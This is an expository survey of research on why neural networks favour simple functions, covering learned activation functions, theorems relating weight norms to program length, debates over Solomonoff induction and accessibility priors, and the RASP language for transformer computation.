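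*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that untrained transformers had an abnormally strong tendency to predict the same next token across thousands of random input sequences, and that this tendency grew with model size and sequence length. Such a model produces compressible text by repeating itself, so part of GPT-2's low score may come from a bias towards constant functions rather than towards short descriptions in general.

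### Tasks that reward complexity

If a network does best when its preferred complexity matches the task, a preference for low complexity should hurt on some tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such tasks by letting an algorithm design the activation function, which was a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on examples left out of training. Each round began with new random weights, so the function couldn't adapt to one particular network.

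On four standard image datasets, the learned functions barely improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU. When networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number on a scale, rather than choose among ten labels, the learned functions were irregular, and the networks that used them were more complex and more accurate.

They also tested 16 tabular datasets. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse on these than decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and a bias towards smooth functions makes this hard to learn. Learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, and for some it was low.

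The gains were largest in modular arithmetic, where ReLU networks often fit the training examples long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. On addition modulo 27, the learned activation functions cut training time about tenfold. A single activation function shared across 22 arithmetic tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

Tuning an activation function to a task should help at least a little, so the gains alone don't show that the simplicity bias was the obstacle. Image classification serves as a control, and there the same tuning brought almost no gain. Image tasks may also differ from one another, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines several types separately instead of treating the bias as good for all of them.

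### What one score misses

Very different functions can have the same score. Vertical and horizontal stripes of equal width have the same average frequency. The function with waves at frequencies 1 and 9 has the same score as a single wave at frequency 3. Teney and colleagues checked random networks for this second problem, where an average hides a mix of frequencies, and found that the frequencies always clustered around one peak, so the average is a reasonable summary. Even so, ReLU and tanh networks produced visibly different patterns that none of the three scores captured.

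Whether depth makes a random ReLU network simpler or more complex also depends on the measure. In simulations by Di Lillo and colleagues, going from 1 layer to 80 lowered the highest frequency needed to account for 99% of the variation, from 2 to 1, but raised the highest frequency needed to account for 99.99%, from 14 to 59. Deep random ReLU functions are nearly flat, with a few sharp spikes.

The appendix to *Neural Redshift* states its main claim as a strict rule: of two architectures, the one whose preferred complexity is closer to the target's will generalise better. The experiments don't support a rule that strong. Matching the complexity helps, but an architecture also has to favour the right kind of complex function. In the modulo task, some activation functions failed whatever constant the researchers chose. In the 2025 experiments, ReLU and learned activation functions reached different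 accuracies on photographs of house numbers at the same level of complexity.

### Whether designers selected for simplicity

If the bias comes from particular components, its presence in nearly all successful networks needs another explanation. Teney and colleagues suggest that designers selected for it by keeping the components that worked on real data, which mostly contain simple patterns. The search that started from ReLU and arrived at something like GELU supports this, because image classification was one of the main tasks on which designers had tested their ideas.

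The usual explanation for the spread of ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation is that they make deep networks easier to train. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the components' popularity alone. The 2025 search also found wave-like activation functions that classified images as well as ReLU, so designers may have settled on one good option among several.

Gating is harder to explain by a preference for simplicity, because it raises complexity. Noam Shazeer found in 2020 that gated layers systematically improve transformers, but *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the reasons as still poorly understood. Designers seem to have selected for performance, which sometimes meant adding complexity. They did not reach the best design for each task, since Teney, Jiang and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) that learned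 activation functions also improve small transformers.

Selection of this kind would also make networks more alike. Most large models now combine residual connections, normalisation and smooth variants of ReLU, so they may find the same functions simple because they share these parts rather than because of anything common to all learners.

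## Theorems linking network weights to program length

Experiments on random networks measure complexity with proxies such as Lempel-Ziv, and several proxies usually fit the results about equally well. Proofs can be more exact, and for a few architectures researchers have proved that a property of the weights, such as their total size, tracks a particular measure of complexity. The measure differs by architecture, and it is the length of the shortest program only for networks that can run in a loop.

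### Looped transformers and shortest programs

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly until one of its units signals a stop. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies a version that gains one blank position with each pass, so its memory has no limit and it can run any program. Each of its weights is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum size.

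To measure the size of a network, add up the squares of its weights and divide by δ², so that the smallest non-zero weight counts as 1. Call this total N. Among all looped transformers that compute a function f, the smallest N satisfies

N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Most large networks train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so pushes N down. A link between small weights and short programs could therefore help explain why they generalise.

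The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. In the first direction, each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to N, so the network has at most N of them. Units with no non-zero incoming weights do nothing in this design, and removing them leaves weight tables with at most about N rows and N columns. The program lists the non-zero weights, using about log₂ N bits for each one's column and only a few more bits per weight to record the number in each row and their values. Adding a fixed program that simulates any looped transformer brings the total to N log₂ N bits plus a constant times N. K(f) can't be more than this, so N can't be much less than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

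Going from a program to a network is harder, because a weight with so few possible values can hold only a few bits. Musat stores the program in the positions of the non-zero weights. For example, a 4-by-4 grid has 120 ways to place two non-zero entries, so their positions hold almost 7 bits. In a large, sparse grid, each non-zero entry holds close to log₂ n bits, where n is the length of the program.

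The network reads the grid using a row counter and a column counter, each a list of units with exactly one switched on. Multiplying the grid by the column counter picks out one column. Adding the row counter and subtracting a threshold then leaves only the entry in the current row. Each pass of the loop reads one entry, writes it into the context and advances the counters. Once the whole program is in the context, another set of weights, which simulates a universal computer, decodes and runs it. These weights are the same for every program, and the counters need few weights compared with the grid.

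For a function whose shortest program is 2^20 bits (about a million), the formula gives 2^20/20, or about 52,000 non-zero weights. That figure is correct only to leading order. Solving N log₂ N = 2^20 instead gives exactly 65,536, which is an equally good approximation to that order. The grid that Musat specifies would contain about 387,000 non-zero weights at this size, and the network would need nearly seven million passes to read it. A grid better suited to this n would reduce the total to about 170,000, including the counters. Musat's grid comes within 10% of the formula only when programs reach about 2^376 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

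### Which of two functions is simpler

The theorem holds whichever universal computer defines K(f), because the translation constant makes almost no difference to the ratio when K(f) is very large. It holds even for a language designed to favor particular functions.

For the same reason, the theorem doesn't determine which of two given functions is simpler for a looped transformer. Suppose f takes 1,000 bits and g takes 1,100 in one language, and another language reverses the order. The looped transformer has its own ranking, because the smallest networks for f and g have definite sizes, but the theorem is consistent with either order. It also doesn't determine the order of f(x) = x and the cubic in the modulo-19 example.

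The theorem allows larger errors than a translation constant does. The ratio can approach 1 while the error keeps growing, as long as the error grows more slowly than K(f). For example, an architecture whose code lengths were always K(f) plus the square root of K(f) would satisfy the same formula, although no constant would limit the difference. The theorem does rank functions whose complexities differ by a large factor, provided both are complex enough. In that case, if g needs a program twice as long as f does, its smallest network will be about twice as large.

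### Circuits, formulas and narrow networks

A network with a fixed number of layers can't run arbitrary programs, and proofs about such networks use measures of complexity other than program length. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates networks with residual connections (ResNets) to Boolean circuits, which compute with AND, OR and NOT gates. Because the functions have real-number outputs, their complexity is measured by the number of gates a circuit needs to compute them to within some error ε.

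A program a few lines long can run a loop a million times, but a circuit uses each gate only once, so it needs separate gates for every step. Circuit size therefore depends on running time as well as program length, and it can be far greater than Kolmogorov complexity for a function with a short but slow program.

Jacot's measure for the network is roughly the sum, over all weights, of each weight's size times its effect on the output. If this sum is R, random pruning can remove all but about R²/ε² connections while changing the output by no more than ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that leaves around 10,000 connections (ignoring constants), however large the original network was. A pruned network is easy to convert into a circuit. Conversely, a ResNet can simulate a circuit by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign.

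The two directions don't match as closely as Musat's. Converting a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so minimising R might produce a circuit with a million gates when the best one has a thousand. Jacot suspects that this happens only when the intermediate steps of the best circuits are very irregular. The ResNet measure also depends on smoothness, so a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has infinite ResNet complexity even though it needs only a tiny circuit.

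This result may make it easier to search for small circuits. No known method does much better than trying them all. Jacot considers functions that are "harder than Monte Carlo", meaning that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Halving the error of an average estimated by random sampling takes four times as many samples, so sampling adds comparatively little computation for these functions. As a result, an average of many such functions is no harder to compute than the functions themselves, up to a constant. This property is called convexity, and it often lets an algorithm reach the best solution through a series of small improvements. Jacot has not proved that gradient descent reaches the best solution here.

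Two-layer networks with very coarse weights have another measure of simplicity, the length of a logical formula. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, proves that a discrete fully connected network corresponds exactly to a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is a list of ANDs joined by ORs. Three-bit majority, for example, is "(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)". A hidden unit can check one of the ANDs, with a weight of 1 for each bit that must be 1, −1 for each bit that must be 0, and 0 for each bit that doesn't matter. The output unit then joins them with OR. The length of the shortest DNF for a function determines the smallest weight norm of a network that computes it.

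Parity shows how much these measures can differ. One short program computes parity for strings of any length. A circuit needs a few gates per bit, so a few hundred for 101 bits. But a DNF has to list every input with an odd number of ones, which is 64 for seven bits and 2^100 for 101 bits. Mingard found that the discrete networks generalise badly on parity.

Majority also has a long DNF formula. On seven bits it needs 35 ANDs of four bits each, although a single ordinary unit with equal weights can compute it. Fully connected networks with ordinary weights therefore have a different description language from discrete ones with the same wiring, because the language also depends on the precision of the weights.

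### Random weights and unused parts

These results concern the smallest network that computes each function. A separate question is which functions random weights are likely to produce, as in the prior that Mingard and colleagues sampled. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that wide networks with random weights are biased towards functions that a much narrower network can compute.

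A simple description language illustrates the mechanism. Suppose every code is a string of C random bits, but the reader stops at the first "END" marker. Short descriptions then turn up most often, as they do under Solomonoff's prior, because the bits after the marker can be anything. This advantage would disappear if every code had to end exactly at its marker and all valid codes were equally likely.

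In a neural network, the unused bits are the weights of units that don't affect the output. Take a two-layer network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, in which each weight has four equally likely values, including zero. Suppose a network with ten hidden units computes the target function. The wide network copies it if ten of its units have the right incoming weights, 100 each, and all 1,000 outgoing weights are right, with zeros for the 990 spare units. The spare units' incoming weights can take any value. That fixes 2,000 weights at two bits each, so the code length of the function is at most 4,000 bits, compared with 202,000 bits to list every weight in the wide network.

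The code length also bounds how much data is needed. If a random network computes the target with probability p, then about −ln(p)/ε examples are enough that, with high probability, a random network that fits them all has an error below ε. In this example, about 28,000 examples are enough for an error below 10%, whereas a bound based on the network's full size gives 1.4 million.

The bound also depends on the design. In a deeper plain network, switching off a spare unit requires zeroing its connection to every unit in use in the next layer. If each unit has its own multiplier, setting that multiplier to zero is enough. Between two layers of 1,000 units, reproducing a layer of ten units fixes about 10,000 weights in the plain design, but only about 2,100 with multipliers. Convolutional networks have similar bounds, with filters in place of units. These are upper limits on code length, so they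 don't prove that two designs rank functions differently.

We also don't know whether narrow networks exist for realistic tasks. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has an error of about 25% on the ImageNet photographs. The bound would account for this error if a network with a twentieth as many channels per layer, and about 159,000 weights in total, labelled every image correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that training might fail to find such a network even if one exists.

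### Random weights and the universal prior

Musat has a partial negative result on whether random weights in a looped transformer give something like Solomonoff's universal prior. Suppose the network grows without limit and all its weights come independently from the same distribution, which may change as the network grows. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, networks with small norms almost never occur. If that number stays finite, nearly all the networks never produce any output, because the few non-zero weights are too scattered to connect. For example, with an expected 1,000 non-zero weights among a billion, the chance of any output is at most 0.2%.

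The case with many non-zero weights is still open, because a network with a large norm can compute a simple function if most of its weights don't matter. This happens in the example from Buzaglo and colleagues, but each extra hidden unit there adds two bits to the bound on the code length, so the guarantee becomes useless as the width goes to infinity.

Each function's probability can't fall exponentially with its smallest norm either, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. About N^N functions have a smallest norm of around N, and N^N grows faster than c^N for any fixed c.

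Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, approaches the same question from singular learning theory, which studies models where many settings of the parameters give the same function. Bushnaq considers a learner that starts with all weight settings in a large box equally likely and updates on each example by Bayes' rule. For any setting w and tolerance ε, its total prediction error in bits over n examples is at most

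C(w, ε) + nε + (the total error of w itself).

C(w, ε) is −log₂ of the fraction of the box where the network's predictions are within ε bits of w's on every possible input. It plays the role of program length and is the code length from the random-weight language, with a tolerance added because the weights are real numbers. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, so it covers a classifier that trains on outdoor photographs and later receives indoor ones. The standard theorems of singular learning theory exclude this case.

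Between two universal computers with enough time and memory, the corresponding bounds differ only by a translation constant. Bushnaq asks whether the same is true between computers and networks. A program can simulate a network, so a constant is plausibly enough in that direction. It probably isn't enough in the other direction for networks in general, since many can't simulate a computer at all. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can, but Bushnaq's attempts at a proof for them multiplied the program length by a factor greater than 1 instead of adding a constant. The difficulty was keeping the unused weights from interfering, whatever their values. On a million-bit program, even a factor of 1.1 would add 100,000 bits, while an interpreter between small universal languages takes only a few hundred.

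### Best solutions and trained networks

Musat also proves that suitable weight decay makes the best solution an almost perfect compressor. The penalty must be about log₂ B bits per unit of norm, where B is the length of the shortest joint description of the function and the data. This cancels the logarithm in the theorem. In the earlier example, 52,000 weights at 20 bits each add up to about a million bits, the same as the program. But the result applies only to the best network across all sizes, and Musat doesn't analyse whether training finds it.

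In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed transformer training objectives that add the length of a description of the weights to the length of the data when encoded using those weights. As the number of layers and the context grow, the minimum of such an objective matches the best possible compression to within a constant. Their proof stores a program in extra input positions and uses the other weights as an interpreter. They caution that one can infer little from these guarantees about a particular finite network, for which the constant may be large and imitating a universal computer may be very inefficient.

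One version of the objective works with gradient descent and encourages the weights to cluster around a few values, so that they take fewer bits to describe. Shaw and colleagues tried it on parity, training on short strings and testing on longer ones. From random starting weights, the network fitted the training data perfectly but got only 60.4% of the longer strings right, compared with 56.4% for ordinary training. Its weights took about 2.8 million bits to describe. They then set the weights with a compiler that turns programs into transformers. These weights took about 870 bits to describe, and the network got every test string right.

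The objective therefore strongly favoured the better network, but training never found it. In a simpler test with a two-layer network, the clusters had merged into one broad cluster, while the hand-set solution used several narrow ones. Shaw and colleagues think this merging may be why the optimiser failed.

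## Arguments over whether networks approximate a universal prior

Random networks often favour simple functions, and for looped transformers Musat's theorem links small weights to short programs. Some researchers go further and suggest that deep learning works because ordinary networks approximate Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that starts from the universal prior. This suggestion has several versions, and people often treat evidence for a weak one as evidence for a strong one.

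### What the claim could mean

The weakest version of the claim that networks approximate a universal prior is that they prefer compressible functions to incompressible ones. A stronger version is that this preference follows Kolmogorov complexity, so a function's code length in the language of the architecture, −log₂ P(f), rises roughly as K(f) does. The strongest version is that a network predicts nearly as well as Solomonoff induction on any data.

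The strongest version can be made exact by measuring a predictor's loss as the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that came next. A predictor that always gives probability 1/2 loses one bit per symbol. Solomonoff induction works like a weighted average of every predictor that a program can express. If one of these predictors has starting weight w, the average gives the data at least w times the probability that predictor gave, so the average's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than that predictor's. For a weight of 2^(−100), the extra loss is at most 100 bits, even on a sequence a billion bits long.

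No neural network can match this guarantee, by an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 and Sterkenburg restates. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol of this sequence. But a short addition to the predictor's code generates the sequence, so Solomonoff induction loses only a limited number of bits on it in total. Networks can therefore at most approximate Solomonoff induction, and much of the dispute is about what "approximate" means.

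### Experiments with GPT-3 and untrained GPT-2

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) present the best-known experimental case in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They start from David Wolpert's 1996 theorem that all learners get exactly 50% of unseen examples right, averaged over every possible way of giving examples one of two labels. They answer that almost all of those labellings are incompressible, unlike real data. A standard compression program shrank a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled it. A learner that favours compressible answers could therefore do well on most tasks that people care about.

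One test for a preference for simplicity in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used a small language for number sequences. Its formulas combine the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, starting from i = 0. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as it would under Solomonoff's prior. The largest version of GPT-3 also gave simple sequences more probability than the smaller versions did.

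This is evidence for the middle version of the claim, but only in one small language. GPT-3 had also trained on a vast amount of text by people who use addition and multiplication, so the preference might come from that text rather than the network.

The researchers therefore repeated the test on untrained copies of GPT-2, using binary sequences. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000… scores 1 and 0101… scores 2. Among sequences ten symbols long, simpler ones were again exponentially more likely. At 100 symbols, random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36, compared with about 98.0 for untrained GPT-2 and between 46 and 61 for trained versions.

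With 100,000 samples, the gap between 98.36 and 98.0 is far too large to be chance, but it is tiny. The average would fall by that much if fewer than four in a thousand sequences repeated a single symbol and the rest were random. The two constant sequences would then be about 10^27 times as common as under pure chance, so a small shift in the average is compatible with a huge preference for particular strings. However, most of the shift came from training on text. The measure also detects only repetition, so a string with ones at the prime-numbered positions scores close to the maximum even though it has a short program.

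Goldblum and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on tabular data, such as records of airline delays, by turning the columns into pixels. The network still generalised well, and a bound based on its compressed size nearly accounted for its test error. But to get networks that compress this well, they confined training to at most 2,000 random directions in the space of weights and then rounded the results. The experiment therefore shows that good solutions with short descriptions exist even in an architecture badly matched to the data, but not that ordinary training tends to find them.

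### Networks as searches for programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) argues instead from the internals of trained networks. Furman hypothesizes that gradient descent searches for simple algorithms made of small, reusable parts, a practical version of what Solomonoff induction does in theory.

The clearest example is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from about 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and, after the delay known as grokking, began to get the others right. Around the same time, its weights came to encode a definite method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles using trigonometric identities. In a much larger network that classifies photographs, a unit that responds to dog heads takes input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

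These are real algorithms, but such clean cases are rare, as Furman acknowledges. The essay compares researchers who find only a mess inside a network to neuroscientists who probe a microprocessor one transistor at a time and miss the program it is running. The comparison explains how a program could go unseen, but it isn't evidence that one exists. In the modular addition example, weight decay drove the switch to the shorter method, so the preference for that method came at least partly from the training rule.

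Furman also lists two open problems. The first is that a small edit can change a program's behaviour completely, whereas a network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so there is no obvious point where one program turns into another. The second is that gradient descent uses only information about how the error changes near the current weights, and nobody has explained how it could find short programs when every known method of searching for them directly takes exponential time.

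Gradient descent can't find some functions that have very short programs, even when suitable weights exist. A pseudorandom function has a short program, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. An ideal Bayesian learner would find one quickly, because it considers every setting of the weights. Training can't do so in any reasonable time, or it would break modern cryptography. Parity is hard for a different reason. A commenter on the essay points out that a network takes roughly n^k steps to learn the parity of k unknown bits out of n, which is 10^20 steps for 10 bits out of 100.

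Another approach is to train a network to imitate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs with a time limit and trained a network to predict the outputs, so that it would learn to find the pattern in any new sequence. This required no real data, but the programs had to be written in a particular language, so a network trained this way learns from examples a prior tied to that language. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any finite set of examples is consistent with any behavior on new ones. They infer that the synthetic data can't fully explain the network's success, and that researchers should look for a nearly universal bias in untrained networks.

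### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with much of the argument from Goldblum's group, but they ask what low complexity is relative to and why anyone should expect it. In September 2026, they proposed replacing simplicity with accessibility. Information is accessible to a learner if the learner needs only a short string to retrieve it. Retrieving *Hamlet* takes a long string if you have to spell out the text, a shorter one if you have software to decompress it, and three words if you know the play by heart. They use the term "information vantage point" for everything a learner can already draw on.

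Formally, the vantage point is a universal computer U with a second input q that holds background information. Let M_q(x) be the probability that U prints a string beginning with x when it runs a random program that can read q. This is Solomonoff's prior conditioned on q. If q contains a Python interpreter, a program needs only the interpreter's address in q to use Python, so the choice of U matters much less.

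Now compare this learner with any rival predictor, whose code is p. Write L for total loss in bits, as before. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, for every sequence x,

L(M_q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I_q(p : x) + constant,

where I_q(p : x) = log₂ [M_pq(x) / M_q(x)], and M_pq is the prior of a learner that can look things up in both p and q. The left side is the regret, the extra loss from using M_q rather than the rival. The right side is the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would shorten the description of x. In other words, a rival can win only by as much as its code already contains about the data. The constant depends on U but not on p, q or x.

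The proof is short. A computer with access to p can run the rival, so M_p does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. The regret is therefore at most log₂ [M_p(x) / M_q(x)] plus that constant. Adding q as background information lowers the probability of x by at most a constant factor, so M_p(x) is at most a constant times M_pq(x). Substituting M_pq(x) for M_p(x) gives the bound, up to a constant.

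Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips and the rival's code happens to contain the results. The rival loses nothing and M_q loses about 1,000 bits, which is exactly the gap the bound allows. If the code instead contains a million random digits unrelated to the data, the older bound, based on the code's length, allows the rival a lead of about a million bits, while the new one allows almost none. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create information about the data, even using random numbers. So nobody can design a much better predictor without already having information that belongs in q.

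The guarantee is only that no accessible alternative will predict much better than M_q, so M_q may still predict poorly. It also assumes unlimited computing time.

The drawback is that people no longer all share one prior. In an appendix, Ebtekar and colleagues note that a finite q can be part of the computer itself, which turns their method back into ordinary Solomonoff induction in a different language. They accept that each person probably has a different vantage point, but suggest that people can still agree on a shared U.

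The same algebra gives the size of the disagreement. For two ideal learners with background information q and s, the loss of the first on x minus the loss of the second is

I_q(s : x) − I_s(q : x),

up to a constant. This is how much s adds about x for the first learner, minus how much q adds for the second. The difference can be large, and both learners still satisfy the guarantee. In the modulo-19 example, a learner whose background information points to x³ − 4x² could favour the cubic without breaking any rule.

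Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that for an untrained network, the background might consist of common computing operations. If so, two architectures built from different operations have different vantage points, and the theory gives no reason to expect them to agree except where they share operations or the data force agreement. They leave open how much of the transformer is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

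### Whether Occam's razor does any work

Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison with Solomonoff induction explains anything about real networks. One reason is that a universal prior depends on the choice of language, and two such priors can differ by any factor on a given sequence. Even for two priors fixed in advance, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Solomonoff's guarantee requires only that the average give every predictor some positive weight, so it does not depend on favoring simpler ones. A learner that gave the million shortest programs almost no weight would still converge on every computable pattern. Sterkenburg concludes that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, does not help explain why the method succeeds.

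That argument is right about success in the long run, but the weights affect how much prediction loss a learner accumulates along the way. Giving a predictor weight 2^(−10) adds at most 10 bits of loss compared with using that predictor alone. With weight 2^(−1,000), the extra loss could reach 1,000 bits, which may be more than the data contain. Weights over infinitely many programs must also add up to at most 1, so nearly all long programs must get tiny weights. A learner with limited data needs most of its weight on predictors that turn out to be useful. Ebtekar's group would put that weight on the accessible predictors, a preference that is defensible but still relative to the learner.

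Sterkenburg argues that any computable method, however bad, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some universal computer. For any such method, there is a universal computer that imitates only that method within some limit on time and program length. The claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rules nothing out until someone specifies the computer in advance.

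Sterkenburg applies this to the sampling experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who saw a qualitative similarity between their networks and Solomonoff induction. The prior they actually found resembles that of a popular compression algorithm. Sterkenburg calls this interesting and possibly significant, but sees no use in treating it as a stand-in for a universal prior. The useful question is which data suit this bias. The middle version of the claim withstands the criticism better than the strongest one, because experimenters can test it by fixing a complexity measure beforehand and checking whether the probabilities follow it.

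### Networks of fixed size

Solomonoff induction compares programs of different lengths, but the networks in one training run all have the same length. A million 16-bit weights take up 16 million bits whatever the network computes, and every pass through the layers takes the same number of steps. Critics conclude that the theory doesn't apply to deep learning at all.

It doesn't matter much that all settings of a network's weights have the same length, because unused units act like the spare bits after the "END" marker in the earlier example. Furman compares a network to a chip with configurable wiring, where configuration files of the same length can produce large or small circuits. The weights set up an "effective program" that may leave much of the network idle. Two settings of the weights can also compute the same function through different effective programs and then respond differently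 to further training. Nobody has yet defined an effective program exactly, and Furman looks to singular learning theory for a definition.

The fixed running time is a more serious difficulty, because a network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to run a long loop. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this limit prevents transformers from implementing many simple algorithms that would generalise well. Letting a model write out intermediate steps relaxes the limit. For a single pass, the natural comparison is with small circuits rather than short programs.

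### Architecture and small data

A commenter on Furman's essay objects that the choice of network and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) both plainly matter, whereas the choice of network should hardly matter if generic networks came with a universal prior. The commenter suggests that algorithmic simplicity can't be the only bias, or that the additive constant in Kolmogorov complexity has a larger effect when data are scarce. In the seven-bit experiments, for example, a translation constant of 200 bits could outweigh all 64 training labels.

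Results from Goldblum and colleagues support the objection. On CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, reached 93.8% accuracy, while ViT, a transformer for images, reached 72.0%. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, ViT did better, with 81.1% to GoogLeNet's 69.8%. If the networks' total losses differed only by a constant, the difference per image would shrink towards zero as the data grew. An 11-point gap in accuracy after a million images is hard to explain by a constant of a few hundred bits. GoogLeNet's small size probably accounts for some of the gap, but a limit on size is itself a departure from a universal prior.

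They combined the two networks and penalised reliance on ViT. The combination roughly matched the better network on both datasets, though it scored three points below GoogLeNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They take this as support for learners that allow every kind of function but prefer simple ones. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the group, returned to this soft preference in a 2025 paper, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a soft preference protects against overfitting only if it suits the problem. In this experiment "simple" meant whatever GoogLeNet could do, and Wilson's group chose GoogLeNet knowing that it does well on small datasets.

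Architectures have short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art image model that fits into 280 characters of code, and picking one of 100 million candidate models takes only 27 bits. A universal learner could include all of them and lose very little. The importance of architecture is therefore compatible with Solomonoff induction as an ideal, but it counts against the idea that any one of those networks already comes close to that ideal.

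## RASP: a programming language for what transformers find simple

One pass through a transformer can't run an arbitrary program, so *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language with the same restrictions. Each RASP operation corresponds to something a transformer layer does, so a short RASP program describes a function that a small transformer should be able to compute.

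### Operations, layers and heads

A RASP program takes a sequence and returns another of the same length. It starts from the tokens and their positions, numbered from 0. Element-wise operations change the value at each position separately, for example by adding 1 to every number. They correspond to the small fully connected (feed-forward) network in each layer.

RASP uses two operations to move information between positions. *Select* compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as holding the same token. *Aggregate* then gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked for it. Together they correspond to an attention head, one of several attention operations that can run side by side in a layer.

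This program reverses a string:

1. `everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)`
2. `share = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if position == 0 else 0)`
3. `n = 1 / share`
4. `mirror = select(position, n - 1 - position, ==)`
5. `output = aggregate(mirror, token)`

For the word "lamp", line 1 marks every pair of positions, because 1 always equals 1. Line 2 puts a 1 at the first position and a 0 at the other three, and the average is 1/4. Line 3 inverts this to get the length, 4. In line 4, position 0 selects position 3, position 1 selects position 2, and so on. Line 5 copies the selected letters, which gives "pmal".

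Lines 1 and 2 need one attention head, and the arithmetic in lines 3 and 4 fits into the feed-forward part of the same layer. The second head needs the length, so it goes in the next layer. The program therefore needs two layers with one head each.

Transformers of this size averaged 99.9% accuracy when Weiss and colleagues trained them to reverse strings. Transformers with only one layer averaged 23.1%, or 41.2% if that layer had two heads. In one trained network, the second layer's attention matched line 4. The first layer seemed to compute the length differently from the program, with extra weight on the last position.

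A RASP program gives only an upper limit on the size of transformer a task needs. The RASP program for sorting takes two layers, but transformers with one layer sorted just as well. There were only 100 possible tokens, so the network could apparently count how often each one occurred and work out the sorted list from the counts.

### Parity and majority change places

The natural parity program for a recurrent network is a machine with two states, even and odd, that switches state whenever it reads a 1. RASP has no loop that runs once per token, so it can't pass a state along the string like this. Its program counts all the ones together and then tests whether the total is odd.

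Both programs are short. A transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity, although the RASP program appears to need only one, because the count takes one attention step and the test for oddness is an element-wise operation. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) proved the two-layer minimum in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* by showing that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows more slowly with length than that of parity. They also constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity.

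RASP makes some functions look simpler than they are for real transformers because it allows any element-wise operation. For example, it can check whether a count is odd in one operation, but the answer changes at every whole number, so a feed-forward network of fixed size has to produce more and more switches as the count grows. RASP also allows position arithmetic that real transformers can't carry out, which is why *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) calls it overly expressive.

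To compute majority, a RASP program only has to check whether the share of ones is at least 1/2. A finite-state machine that reads 101 bits in order needs at least 51 states, one for each possible number of ones in the first 50. Parity is therefore simpler than majority for finite-state machines, but the order reverses in a language that can compare counts but can't test whether a count is odd. Real recurrent networks can also store a running count as a number, so both functions may be easy for them.

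### From programs to weights

Weiss and colleagues' compiler worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but it did not produce the weights. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that does. This gives researchers a network whose algorithm they know exactly, so they can check whether interpretability methods recover it. *ALTA* (2024) uses a related compiler to study which algorithms transformers can express and which they can learn.

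*ALTA* also warns that compiled models may not have the properties of trained ones. Compiled weights are distributed differently, so the experiments in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) needed an extra step to turn Tracr's output into networks with weights distributed like those that gradient descent produces. Compiling a program proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never reach them, as happened with the parity network that Shaw and colleagues compiled.

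### Short programs and longer inputs

Researchers can find out which program a network has learned by training it on short inputs and testing it on longer ones. Its answers on the longer inputs show its inductive bias.

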